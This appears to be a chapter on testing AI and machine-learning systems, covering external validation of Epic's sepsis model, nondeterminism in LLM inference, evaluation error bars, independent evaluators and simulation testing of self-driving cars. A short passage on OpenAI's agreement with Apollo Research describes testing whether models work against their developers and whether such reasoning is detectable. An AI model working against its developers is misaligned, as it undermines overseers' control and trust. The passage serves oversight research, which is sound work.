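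The first three tests involve reading measurements of quantum dots (tiny electronic devices), checking genetic variants, and recognising public-safety incidents in video frames. On the genetic test, the example model in NIST's *AITE Test Results* had an average error rate of 0.56 (confidence interval 0.55 to 0.57). This measure averages the rates of two kinds of mistake, so the model did slightly worse than tossing a coin, which would give 0.50.

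Keeping test data secret does not address distribution shift. Results on genetic images from one laboratory still do not show how a model will perform on images from another, and NIST's *FAQs* warn users not to expect similar results on new data and tasks. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the data for faults. OpenAI's engineers found the faults in SWE-bench Verified by reading its problems and tests, but NIST and its data providers have to find any such faults in a sealed dataset themselves.

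### External validation step by step

External validation deals with distribution shift directly, by testing a model on data from a place, group or period that played no part in building it. For a medical model that warns of an illness, it might go as follows:

1. The evaluators fix the model, the score at which it raises an alert, and the definition of the illness. They also decide which moment counts as too late for a warning.
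2. They split the data by time, for instance by training on patients from 2023 and testing on patients from 2024.
3. They test at hospitals that supplied no training data, and report each hospital separately.
4. They break down the results by group, such as age, sex or ward, and check whether any group was missing from the training data.
5. They compare ranking ability, calibration and alert burden across all these splits.

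The usual measure of ranking ability is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the illness gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match what happens, so that about 20 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20 per cent turn out to be ill. Calibration can worsen while the AUROC stays the same. For example, halving every predicted risk does not change the AUROC, because the patients stay in the same order, but it makes a well-calibrated model underestimate risk by half.

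Alert burden is the number of alerts that staff must handle for each real case. It depends on how common the illness is. If a model catches a share s of ill patients and wrongly flags a share f of the others, and a share p of all patients are ill, then the share of flagged patients who are really ill is

s × p / (s × p + f × (1 − p)).

If 4.1% of patients have an illness, and a model detects 60% of them but also flags 17% of patients without it, only 13% of its alarms are correct. That is about seven false alarms for every case it detects. At a hospital where the illness is half as common, the same model would produce about 14 false alarms per detected case, even if its detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same.

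### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic, a company that sells medical-records software, released a model that scores hospital patients for their risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model.

In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues published a test of the model on almost 40,000 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, where its AUROC was 0.63. The model raised alerts for nearly one in five patients but still missed two-thirds of those with sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that only 12 per cent of the patients the model flagged developed sepsis.

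The change of hospital explains only part of the drop. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Wong's team used a definition closer to the one US health agencies use, and discarded scores recorded after a clinician had stepped in. Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to patients.

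Another Michigan team tested how the model's ranking ability changed with the timing of its scores, using scores it had already produced for 77,000 adults. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) summarises the results. Over the whole stay, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87 per cent of the time. The figure fell to 62 per cent when the team used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53 per cent when it used only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Doctors order that test when they suspect an infection, so the model appears to have relied on signs of their suspicion. A test at a new hospital would not reveal this leakage of later information unless the evaluators also cut off the data at the right moment.

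Results at other hospitals varied just as much. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that earlier external validations ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, the highest value Epic had claimed.

Epic released version 2 of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses a different method from version 1, and each hospital can retrain it on its own past patients. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 on 227,091 visits to four health systems, using only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis.

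| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Alert threshold that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Alerts per case in the next 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 26 |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 21 |

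This time the results agreed with the developer's figures. Version 2 beat version 1 at every site, and its AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.90 when the researchers kept only scores from before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis. But the thresholds differ so much between hospitals that one hospital cannot use another's. With Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would catch far fewer than 60 per cent of its cases. The share of flagged patients who have sepsis also depends on how common sepsis is at the hospital. This share was smaller at MetroHealth than at Oregon, where sepsis is more common, even though MetroHealth has the higher AUROC.

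The 60 per cent figure also excludes some patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour of a visit if no blood count was available, and they excluded patients who developed sepsis in that time. These exclusions removed 30 per cent of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If none of those patients would have received a useful warning, the model caught about 42 per cent of all cases there. The results may also slightly overstate the model's performance because version 2 was already sending alerts to staff. An alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which are part of the study's definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues found no change in the sepsis rate after the switch, which makes a large effect less likely.

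Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* by hiding the scores from clinicians. They trained version 2 on patients from early 2023 at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals around Boston, and tested it on 198,494 visits in 2024. The AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three common definitions of sepsis they used. It varied almost as much between definitions at this one hospital group as it did between the four health systems.

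The mix of patients mattered even more. About two-thirds of the visits were by people treated in the emergency department and sent home. Few of them had sepsis, and most were easy to rank below the seriously ill. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75, compared with 0.89 overall on the same definition. Calibration was also poor: the scores, treated as probabilities, were off by an average of about 5 percentage points, although only 2.9 per cent of visits involved sepsis.

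All five health systems trained or adjusted version 2 on their own patients before testing it, so these studies cannot show how well it works without that step. Local training also gives Emory and Michigan different models under the same name, and even models trained the same way can behave differently in use. Wong and colleagues therefore advise every hospital to run its own validation. According to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations were using version 2 as of August 2025, and more than 100 were still using version 1.

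## Repeating a test to see whether the result holds

A hospital that has validated its own copy of a sepsis model still doesn't know whether a second test would give the same result. Repeating a test can answer four separate questions:

- Does the same model give the same answer twice?
- Does it behave the same way on different hardware?
- If the developers train it again, do they get an equivalent model?
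- Does an independent team get the same result?

A model can do well on one kind of repeat test and badly on another. For example, a sepsis model may give the same score every time it runs on a patient's data, but give that patient a very different score after it is retrained.

### Asking the same question twice

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a program picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the program always picks the most probable token, so in theory the same prompt always produces the same answer.

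Repeating a test often gives a different result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by Thinking Machines, describes a September 2025 experiment in which a large model, Qwen3-235B, answered the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It gave 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are true, but each token depends on the ones before it, so a harmless early difference can lead to a larger one.

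The underlying cause is rounding. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits calculates (1000 + 4) + 4 as 1000, because it rounds 1004 down to 1000 both times. But it calculates 1000 + (4 + 4) as 1010, because it rounds 1008 up. Language models add up long lists of numbers, and when two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one gets the higher probability.

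The order of the additions changes with the number of requests that the server handles together, called the batch size. The software splits up the additions differently for small and large batches to keep the whole chip busy, so one user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the server at that moment. Thinking Machines ruled out a common explanation, that chips do many additions in parallel and finish them in an unpredictable sequence. The company multiplied the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times on one chip and got exactly the same result each time.

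To fix this, Thinking Machines rewrote the operations that add up long lists so that they use the same order for every batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical, but the new operations were slower. In a test on a smaller model, 1,000 answers took 42 seconds instead of 26.

That is a reasonable trade-off for someone investigating a failure, who needs to reproduce it on demand. Getting the same output each time does not make the model more accurate, since it will also repeat its wrong answers.

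### How far a score can move by chance

By the same formula as for the pneumonia model, a score of 80 per cent on 1,000 independent questions has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 77.5 to 82.5 per cent. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits this uncertainty into two parts. Another set of questions might have been easier or harder, and the model might have answered the same questions differently. With n questions and K answers to each, the variance of the score is

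(V + W/K) / n,

where V measures how much the model's chance of success differs between questions, and W measures how much its answers to a single question vary. Asking each question more often shrinks only the second part.

Whether the first part matters depends on what the score is used to claim. The NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all questions of that kind. For benchmark accuracy, the choice of questions adds no uncertainty, so V drops out of the formula.

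Miller gives an example in which the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, which makes V 1/12 and W 1/6. With 1,000 questions, the standard errors in percentage points are:

| Answers per question | Generalized accuracy | Benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| No limit | 0.9 | 0 |

If a tester asks 1,000 questions four times each and treats the 4,000 results as independent questions, the standard error comes out at 0.8 points. The correct figure for a claim about questions of that kind in general is larger, at 1.1 points. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, points out that two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy even when it is unclear which has the higher generalized accuracy.

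Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to get rid of the variation in answers, because doing so changes what testers are measuring. For example, if a model's chance of success on the questions in a true-or-false test is spread evenly between one-third and 1, it gets 67 per cent right on average. At temperature zero, it always gives its more likely answer, so it gets every question right where its chance was above one half, and it scores 75 per cent.

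Related questions increase the standard error for the same reason that ten X-rays of one patient give less information than X-rays of ten patients. Miller calculated the effect on results from Anthropic's models. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which has 2,500 questions made by translating 250 school maths problems, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On RACE-H, another reading test, it barely changed.

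When two models answer the same questions, comparing their results question by question usually gives a more precise estimate of the difference between them, without requiring more questions. Suppose one model scores 80 per cent and another 83 per cent on the same 1,000 independent questions. If the tester treats the two scores as unrelated, the standard error of the difference is about 1.7 points and the confidence interval runs from −0.4 to 6.4, so the second model might be no better. But models tend to get the same questions wrong, and questions that both get right or both get wrong don't help the tester decide which is better. If the correlation between their results is 0.5, the standard error falls to 1.2 points and the interval runs from 0.6 to 5.4, so the second model probably is better.

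Keller and colleagues use a statistical model that estimates an ability for each language model and a difficulty for each question. They tried it on results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. It gave narrower confidence intervals for generalized accuracy, though it needs more assumptions about the data. The difficulty estimates can also reveal odd questions. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models.

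### Succeeding every time

An average can hide unreliable behaviour, which matters most for agents, models that carry out a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser. Take an agent that books the right flight 90 per cent of the time. If its attempts are independent, the chance that it gets eight bookings in a row right is

0.9^8 ≈ 43%.

Evaluators report different measures for different uses. If someone can check eight attempts and keep the best, the relevant figure is the chance that at least one succeeds, which is over 99.99 per cent. For a customer service agent, the relevant figure is the 43 per cent chance that all eight succeed, because each customer gets only one attempt and expects it to work.

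Assuming that runs are independent makes a large difference. Suppose the agent always succeeds on 90 per cent of routes and always fails on the rest. It still averages 90 per cent, but now it succeeds eight times in a row on 90 per cent of routes. Its developers can also warn users about the other routes, which they could not do if the failures were random. Real agents fall somewhere between these extremes, so testers have to repeat each task instead of calculating the rate of repeated success from the average.

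Keller and colleagues' method distinguishes consistent answers to the same question from varying ones. A group of language models averaged about 83 per cent on each of two tasks, solving word problems about small tables of data and judging whether logical arguments are valid. According to NIST, the models answered individual table questions more consistently than individual logic questions. A model with this average could get anywhere from 23 to 83 per cent of the questions right eight times in a row. For the table questions, the share should be nearer the top of that range.

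Eight successes are still almost no evidence about a failure that happens once in 10,000 attempts, which takes far more testing to detect.

### Running the same model on different hardware

Anthropic runs its Claude models on three kinds of chip, made by Amazon, Google and Nvidia, and aims for the same quality on all of them. In August and early September 2025 three faults in the surrounding software made some answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes them:

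- **Requests sent to the wrong servers.** From 5 August, some short requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for very long inputs. This affected 0.8 per cent of requests at first. A routine change to how Anthropic spread the load then raised the share to 16 per cent in the worst hour, on 31 August.
- **Corrupted output.** From 25 August, a wrong setting on servers with Google's chips occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Some people who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an answer.
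- **A compiler fault.** A compiler turns source code into instructions for a chip. The one for Google's chips contained an error that sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration.

In December 2024 Anthropic noticed that the most probable token occasionally disappeared at temperature zero. Parts of the program worked at different levels of precision, so they could rank different tokens as most probable. Engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding the compiler fault. This fault made a fast method for finding the most probable tokens give completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

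Anthropic had checked its changes with benchmarks, safety tests and spot checks, and tried them on small groups of users first. It gives several reasons why it still missed the faults. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so it may still answer a test question correctly even when one token was wrong. The symptoms differed between platforms, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic also admits it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

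Noise can easily hide such a fault. Suppose Anthropic had run a 1,000-question test in mid-August, through the same servers as its customers, on a model that normally scores 80 per cent. Even if every misrouted question had produced a wrong answer, the score would have dropped by only about 0.6 points, half the standard error. At the peak, the drop could have reached 13 points, large enough to notice easily, but only by testing the live system at that time. Anthropic has since promised to run quality tests continuously on its production systems, and has developed tests that better distinguish working systems from broken ones.

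An average also hides how unevenly users were affected. About 30 per cent of those using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people got a run of bad answers while others saw nothing wrong.

### Training the model again

Training involves random choices, such as the starting values of a network's parameters and the order of the training examples. A number called the random seed determines these choices. If developers change only the seed, they get a model with different parameters. It usually scores almost the same on held-out data but may behave differently on other data.

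D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data. They illustrate the idea with a simple model of an epidemic. Early on, the number of infections grows at a rate of

β − 1/D,

where β is the rate at which an infected person infects others and D is how many days they stay infectious. Early case numbers reveal only this difference. Growth of 0.1 a day fits β = 0.2 and D = 10, but it fits β = 0.6 and D = 2 equally well. With the first pair, about 15 per cent of the population is infected at the peak. With the second it is about 1.5 per cent. No amount of testing on early data can show which forecast is right.

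To look for the same problem in larger models, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the seed. They also made 30 copies of BiT, a more capable classifier, repeating only the final stage of training. They then ran stress tests, which check a model on inputs chosen to be difficult in a particular way. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

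| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out pictures | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Heavily pixelated pictures | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Pictures with altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Pictures with motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Objects in unusual positions and settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The scores of the ResNet-50 copies varied about 24 times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones. A copy's ordinary score was a poor guide to its score on pixelated pictures, so developers who chose the copy with the best held-out score would be choosing more or less at random. However, every copy did badly on pixelated pictures, and the average score fell by 56 points. That drop was far larger than the differences between seeds, so distribution shift was the larger problem for these classifiers, and variation between training runs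 added to it.

D'Amour and colleagues made ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies' AUROCs varied more on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. The test used only 287 pictures from the new camera, but chance would not easily explain the extra variation. Two copies had almost identical calibration on the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one, so a clinic with that camera could get well-calibrated risks from one copy and misleading risks from another. The evidence was weaker for a model that classifies skin conditions. Its accuracy on some skin types varied between copies, but small samples could explain the variation for most of those types.

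Language models showed the effect too. The researchers trained BERT, an early language model, from scratch five times and adapted each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The 100 resulting models agreed with human ratings about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90. They differed much more in how much they relied on gender stereotypes, for example by treating "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" than to "a woman is walking". The correlation between a model's gender associations for occupations and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

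A validation result applies only to the set of parameters that was tested. Developers who retrain a model need to repeat both the stress tests and the held-out test, even if they used the same data and code. They can also train several copies and use the stress tests to choose between them. This takes little compute for a retinal model, but it is rarely practical for the largest language models, except in the later stages of training, which take less compute.

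### Testing by an independent team

An independent team can repeat the developer's own test or design a new one. Repeating a test is difficult because the prompt wording, number of attempts and marking method can all change the score. NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". It invited comments on a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, until 31 March 2026.

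The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union, built on that draft in its guidance for outside testers, *Best Practice* (2026). The guidance recommends marking every model's answers by the same rules, but allows different prompts for different models if the aim is to find out the most each can do. It advises testers to record every change to their procedure and its effect on the results. If a model does the marking, it advises them to compare the model's marks with human judgements on a representative sample. The guidance also notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to be reproducible.

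A second team that uses the same faulty questions will reproduce the same wrong result. For example, any competent group could have reproduced a score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified without noticing that many of the benchmark's hidden tests rejected correct code. New tests by outsiders are more informative than repeating the old ones, but outsiders need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model.

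In the United States, much of this testing goes through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on still unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, so that testers can measure what a model can do rather than how often it refuses. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings, which outsiders cannot check, as with NIST's sealed datasets.

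Outside testers have often received only the final version of a model, shortly before release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the safety research group Apollo Research, argues that this is too late, because a company may use a dangerous model internally long before releasing it. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model, so testing the model alone cannot reveal them. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access as employees.

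Several companies promised such access in September 2026. The following month, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, which will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help attackers or competitors, but outsiders can examine the evidence and publish their conclusions.

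OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at the company, testing four claims:

1. Training did not reward models for working against their developers.
2. Demanding tests do not provoke such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
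4. If a model reasoned about doing it, OpenAI could detect that reasoning.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Readers can therefore see where evidence is missing, but not what it was. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and the choice of organisations but thinks they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

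More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations have signed a letter on what independence should require. Under the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), evaluators should control what they publish and have no other significant business with the company. AI companies should not own or govern them, and no payment should depend on what they find. A company could still pay a fixed fee, so evaluators would still have a reason to please it. One of OpenAI's four partners, Goodfire, studies the inner workings of models, and its findings will go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work than independent assessment.

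*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have also attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long funded work on AI risk. To address differences in outlook, the signatories propose that each company admit several organisations and let them publish their disagreements. That would work best if more than one of them examined the same claim, but OpenAI has given each of its four partners a different focus.

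## Testing in simulated environments

Most of the tests described so far give a model an input and score its answer. These tests aren't enough for driving software, because each decision it makes changes the situation it faces next. A simulator calculates these changes, so developers can test the software in thousands of dangerous situations without endangering anyone.

### Building and scoring a scenario

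Developers first define the operating conditions, which the car industry calls the operational design domain. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's summary of the UN's draft rules on automated driving, lists what a manufacturer must describe: geographic limits, types of road, speed limits, weather, lighting and other traffic.

They then collect situations that can arise in those conditions. Driving logs cover common situations but contain few crashes. Crash records show what goes wrong for human drivers, who get tired and drunk, but may leave out situations that confuse only software. Experts can add unrecorded situations, but only ones they think of. Sharing scenarios helps fill these gaps. In September 2026, the UN's working party on automated vehicles set up a task force on exchanging scenario information, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website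 that tracks vehicle rules.

In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) distinguish four levels of detail in turning a situation into a test. A functional scenario describes the situation in ordinary language, such as "a slower car cuts in on a motorway". An abstract scenario puts that description into a form a computer can read. A logical scenario adds a range for each parameter, such as a gap of 5 to 50 metres. A concrete scenario picks one value from each range and is the only kind the simulator can run.

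Suppose the slower car moves in 25 metres ahead. The software takes half a second to react, then brakes until the two speeds match. For a difference in speed v, a reaction time r and a braking rate a, the gap shrinks by

v × r + v² / (2a).

If the car can brake at 6 m/s² on a dry road and 4 m/s² on a wet one, the gap shrinks by these distances:

| Difference in speed | Dry road | Wet road |
|---|---|---|
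| 8 m/s | 9.3 m | 12.0 m |
| 14 m/s | 23.3 m | 31.5 m |

The car uses up the 25 metres and collides only when a large difference in speed is combined with a wet road. Testers who tried higher speeds only on a dry road, and then tested a wet road at the lower speed, would miss this collision.

Near misses are worth scoring as well as collisions. At 14 m/s on a dry road, the smallest gap between the cars is 1.7 metres. In October 2026 the European Commission presented research on which measurements best separate crashes from normal driving, using American recordings containing 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, the distance to the vehicle in front had an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.83 for time to collision, which is how long the cars would take to hit each other at their current speeds.

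### Recorded and reactive road users

The easiest way to simulate traffic is to replay a log of a real drive. Every other car follows its recorded path, whatever the software under test does. This is realistic until the software drives differently from the car that recorded the log.

If a new version of the driving software brakes earlier in a replayed log than the old version did, the car behind keeps to its recorded path and hits the test vehicle, although a real driver would have slowed down. The opposite error is harder to notice. If the new version pulls out in front of a lorry that the old version waited for, the replayed lorry carries on as recorded and the simulation may show no collision, although a real lorry driver might have braked hard and been hit from behind.

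Simulated road users that react avoid both errors but depend on assumptions about how people behave. Simple ones follow a rule, such as keeping two seconds behind the vehicle ahead, while others are trained on recordings of real drivers. (Language models similarly act as users in tests of chatbots.) If the simulated drivers yield too readily, software that cuts into every gap will look safe because the other vehicles make room.

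Other road users' reactions also matter when testers judge a decision afterwards. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, point out that a safe outcome after braking does not show that braking was necessary. To find out, testers must reconstruct what would have happened without braking, including how other road users might have behaved. Salako and Muhammad warn that this reconstruction depends on the model used and may be inconclusive.

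### Why testers cannot try every case

Ten values for each of four parameters give 10⁴ = 10,000 concrete scenarios, which a developer can run overnight. Ten parameters give 10¹⁰, or 10 billion, scenarios. At one second each, one computer would need about 317 years to run them. A thousand computers could finish in about four months, but the developer would have to run every scenario again for the next version of the software.

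Ten values per parameter is also an arbitrary choice. If the testers try gaps of 5, 10, 15 metres and so on, they will miss a fault that appears only between 21 and 24 metres.

Choosing simulated driving scenarios at random is not a reliable way to find failures, because most driving is uneventful. Random selection would also have been unlikely to find some of the near-collisions involving the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu.

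### Searching for failures

A guided search uses the result of each run to choose the next one. In the simplest version, the program keeps changing the parameters in whichever direction reduces the smallest gap between the car and anything it could hit. This can find a crash quickly, but the crash is often unrealistic, such as one in which a pedestrian sprints at the car from behind a hedge.

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced it in 2015 for ACAS X, the family of systems to which ACAS Xu belongs, and researchers later applied it to cars approaching a pedestrian crossing. At each time step, the search program chooses a disturbance, such as a pedestrian speeding up or a sensor misjudging a distance. A model of normal behaviour gives each disturbance a probability p. The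 score of a run with T steps is

log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T,

with a large penalty if the run ends without a failure. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the failing run with the highest score is also the most probable. The program learns by trial and error which disturbances raise the score.

If one crash requires a single leap into the road with a probability of one in a million, and another requires three ordinary lapses with a probability of 1 in 20 each, the second crash has a probability of 1 in 8,000. That makes it 125 times as likely, so developers should deal with it first.

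The search gives developers an example of a failure to study, but it doesn't estimate the failure rate. A thousand different crashes, each less probable than the one it found, could together contribute more to that rate. If the search finds no failure, one may still exist. The ranking also depends on the assumed probabilities, which are least certain for rare behaviour. Some of the crashes will also be unavoidable for any driver.

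*Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) describes a later method that does estimate failure rates. The team trained simulated vehicles to drive normally most of the time but occasionally make a dangerous move when it is likely to test the software. Such training is difficult because moments that affect safety are very rare in traffic, so the team removed the uneventful moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together. They then tested a real automated car on highway and urban test tracks, using augmented reality to add the simulated vehicles.

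Simulating dangerous events more often than they occur in normal traffic made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than waiting for them on the road. The team corrected for the raised frequency with importance sampling, which gives a result less weight the more the test has raised its frequency. The accuracy of this correction depends on the model of normal driving. If real drivers cut in twice as often as the model assumes, the estimate will be wrong however many runs the team makes.

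### Testing the simulator

Fidelity is how closely a test environment behaves like the real one in the respects that affect the result. In the cut-in, even a small error can change the result. If the simulator lets the car brake at 6 m/s² on a wet road, where a real car can brake at only 4 m/s², the gap shrinks by 23.3 metres instead of 31.5 and the test misses a collision. If the simulator adds a fifth of a second to the software's reaction time, the gap on a dry road shrinks by 26.1 metres, and the simulated car has a collision that the real one would avoid.

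Zhao and colleagues call a hazard that the simulator misses catastrophic and one that it invents often tolerable. Engineers lose time investigating an invented crash, but they may discover the error when they do. Nobody investigates a run that went well because the simulator missed a hazard.

Learned simulators make these errors harder to find. Older simulators draw scenes from hand-built three-dimensional models, whereas learned simulators generate them after training on recordings. GAIA-2, which the British company Wayve described in March 2025, generates video for several cameras at once and lets engineers set the weather, the road layout and the positions of other vehicles. Waymo's World Model, introduced in February 2026 and built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, generates camera images and lidar (laser-ranging) data and can depict events that a fleet has almost never recorded, such as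 a tornado. A generated scene can look convincing but show a car sliding the wrong distance in the rain, and engineers may have no recording of a tornado to compare with a generated one.

The most direct way to check a simulator is to run the same concrete scenario in it and on a test track. Testers compare when the car starts to brake, the path it takes and how close it comes to other objects. If the simulated car brakes a second earlier than the real one, they can look for the cause. But a track has no real traffic, and testers can run only a small number of scenarios there.

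Zhao and colleagues propose a statistical check on the overall results. Testers estimate the failure rate from real driving, θ̂ʳ, and from simulation, θ̂ˢ. The simulator passes if

Pr(|θ̂ˢ − θ̂ʳ| < ε) > 1 − α,

where ε is the largest acceptable difference and α the acceptable chance of exceeding it. Their invented example uses near misses as failures, with a tolerance of 2 percentage points and a required probability of 95 per cent.

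| Stage | Near misses on the road | Near misses in simulation | Probability that the gap is within 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 17 of 500 (3.4%) | 45 of 2,000 (2.25%) | 83% |
| Twice as many simulated runs | Same | 102 of 4,000 (2.55%) | 91% |
| Improved simulator | Same | 58 of 2,000 (2.9%) | Just over 95% |

The extra runs seem to help, but mainly because the simulated rate happened to rise. If it had stayed at 2.25 per cent, the probability would have reached only 84 per cent. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 500 scenarios on the road, and more simulation cannot reduce that part.

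The approved simulator then runs 50,000 scenarios and gives a near-miss rate of 2.83 per cent, with a confidence interval of about 2.7 to 3.0. This interval applies only to the rate in the simulator, and the road results are compatible with any rate from about 2 to 5 per cent.

If testers keep adjusting a simulator until it matches the same 500 road scenarios, they are tuning it on their test data and need new road results for a fair comparison. Zhao and colleagues recommend repeating the comparison after release, when more road data become available.

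Near misses can be as frequent in the simulator as on the road but happen in different situations. For example, those on the road might all involve cyclists at dusk, while those in the simulator might all be cut-ins. The check is also weakest for the events that matter most, because they are rare. If a fatal crash happens once in a million scenarios, 500 scenarios on the road will almost certainly contain none, and a simulator in which crashes are impossible would match that result. Zhao and colleagues therefore also want evidence about the simulator's physics and the quality of its development.

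### When to stop, and how much risk remains

Even with a perfect simulator, developers have to decide when they have run enough scenarios. They often stop once they have covered a list, such as every type of junction in every kind of weather. Zhao and colleagues object that covering such a list does not establish the probability of a crash, and they want a stopping rule that depends on how much risk the assessors will accept.

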